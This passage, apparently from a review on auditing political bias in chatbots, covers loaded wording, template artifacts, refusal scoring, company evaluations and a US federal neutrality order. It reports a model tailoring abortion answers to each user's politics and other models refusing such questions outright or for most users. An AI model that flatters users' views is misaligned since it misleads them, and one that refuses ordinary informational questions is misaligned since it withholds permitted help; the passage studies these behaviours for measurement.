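The wording of a question can have a similar effect. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, asked ten models pairs of questions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the term reversed which side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) and 4.2% for closed ones.

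Even questions that an auditor considers neutral can bias a model's answers. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compared questions built from fixed templates with more natural ones that a language model wrote. On a scale from −2 to +2, where negative scores favour urgent action, GPT 5.4 mini's answers to neutral requests for information about climate change averaged −1.63 with templates and −0.39 with natural questions. The templates included the phrase "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which the model seems to have taken to imply that the problem was serious. The three judges agreed well on both sets of answers, so checking their agreement would not have revealed the problem with the questions.

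Loaded questions would be another source of error for a forum scorer. If a user writes "illegal immigrants" and the chatbot repeats the phrase, the answer's score could rise even though its position stayed the same. The chatbot would then appear to have adapted to the user's politics when it had only adopted the user's vocabulary. Fu and colleagues assume that their judges' biases stay about the same whatever the user says, and so cancel when conditions are compared. Repeated vocabulary could make that assumption false.

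Averages can also hide which users get an answer. On abortion, Timoneda found that GPT-5.5 answered nearly everyone and shifted its answers towards each user's views, averaging 8.40 for strongly liberal users and 4.82 for strongly conservative ones, where 10 means abortion should be legal in all cases. Gemma refused every time. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and almost never for anyone else. If an auditor scores each refusal as 5, both Gemma and Claude appear centrist. A reward model makes this worse because it scores a refusal without recording that it was one. Auditors should identify refusals first, report them separately for each group of users, and score only the remaining answers.

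### Company tests and US federal rules

OpenAI's October 2025 evaluation of political bias uses about 500 prompts written with five political slants and grades the answers for bias. Anthropic's November 2025 evaluation makes paired requests for opposing positions and scores the responses for even-handedness and refusals. Using pairs partly avoids the problem of deciding what counts as neutral, because the test compares how a model treats two requests instead of measuring how far each answer is from neutral. The comparison still depends on the two requests being equally reasonable.

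Both evaluations have reasonable content validity for what they cover, since they include requests from more than one side. However, Timoneda notes that both use single questions, so they can't detect a chatbot that changes its position as it learns about a user over a conversation. According to Stray and colleagues, neither tests its results against human evaluations or rigorously defines terms such as "balance" and "bias". A good score is therefore evidence that a model passes the company's own test, but to show that the test measures political bias, the companies would need to compare its grades with the judgments of readers from both sides.

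A July 2025 executive order requires the language models that US federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. It directs developers not to intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to put these principles into contracts and to collect vendor documents such as model cards and acceptable-use policies.

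The order is partly about what developers intend, which can't be determined by scoring a model's answers. A model can lean left because of its pretraining text, even if no one intended it. Documents about training are better evidence of intent but poor evidence of how the model answers a question on immigration. An agency that also wants to test the answers has to choose its own definition of neutral, and that choice can determine whether the model passes. For example, a model that declines every question about abortion could pass a test of perceived slant but fail a test of balanced approval.
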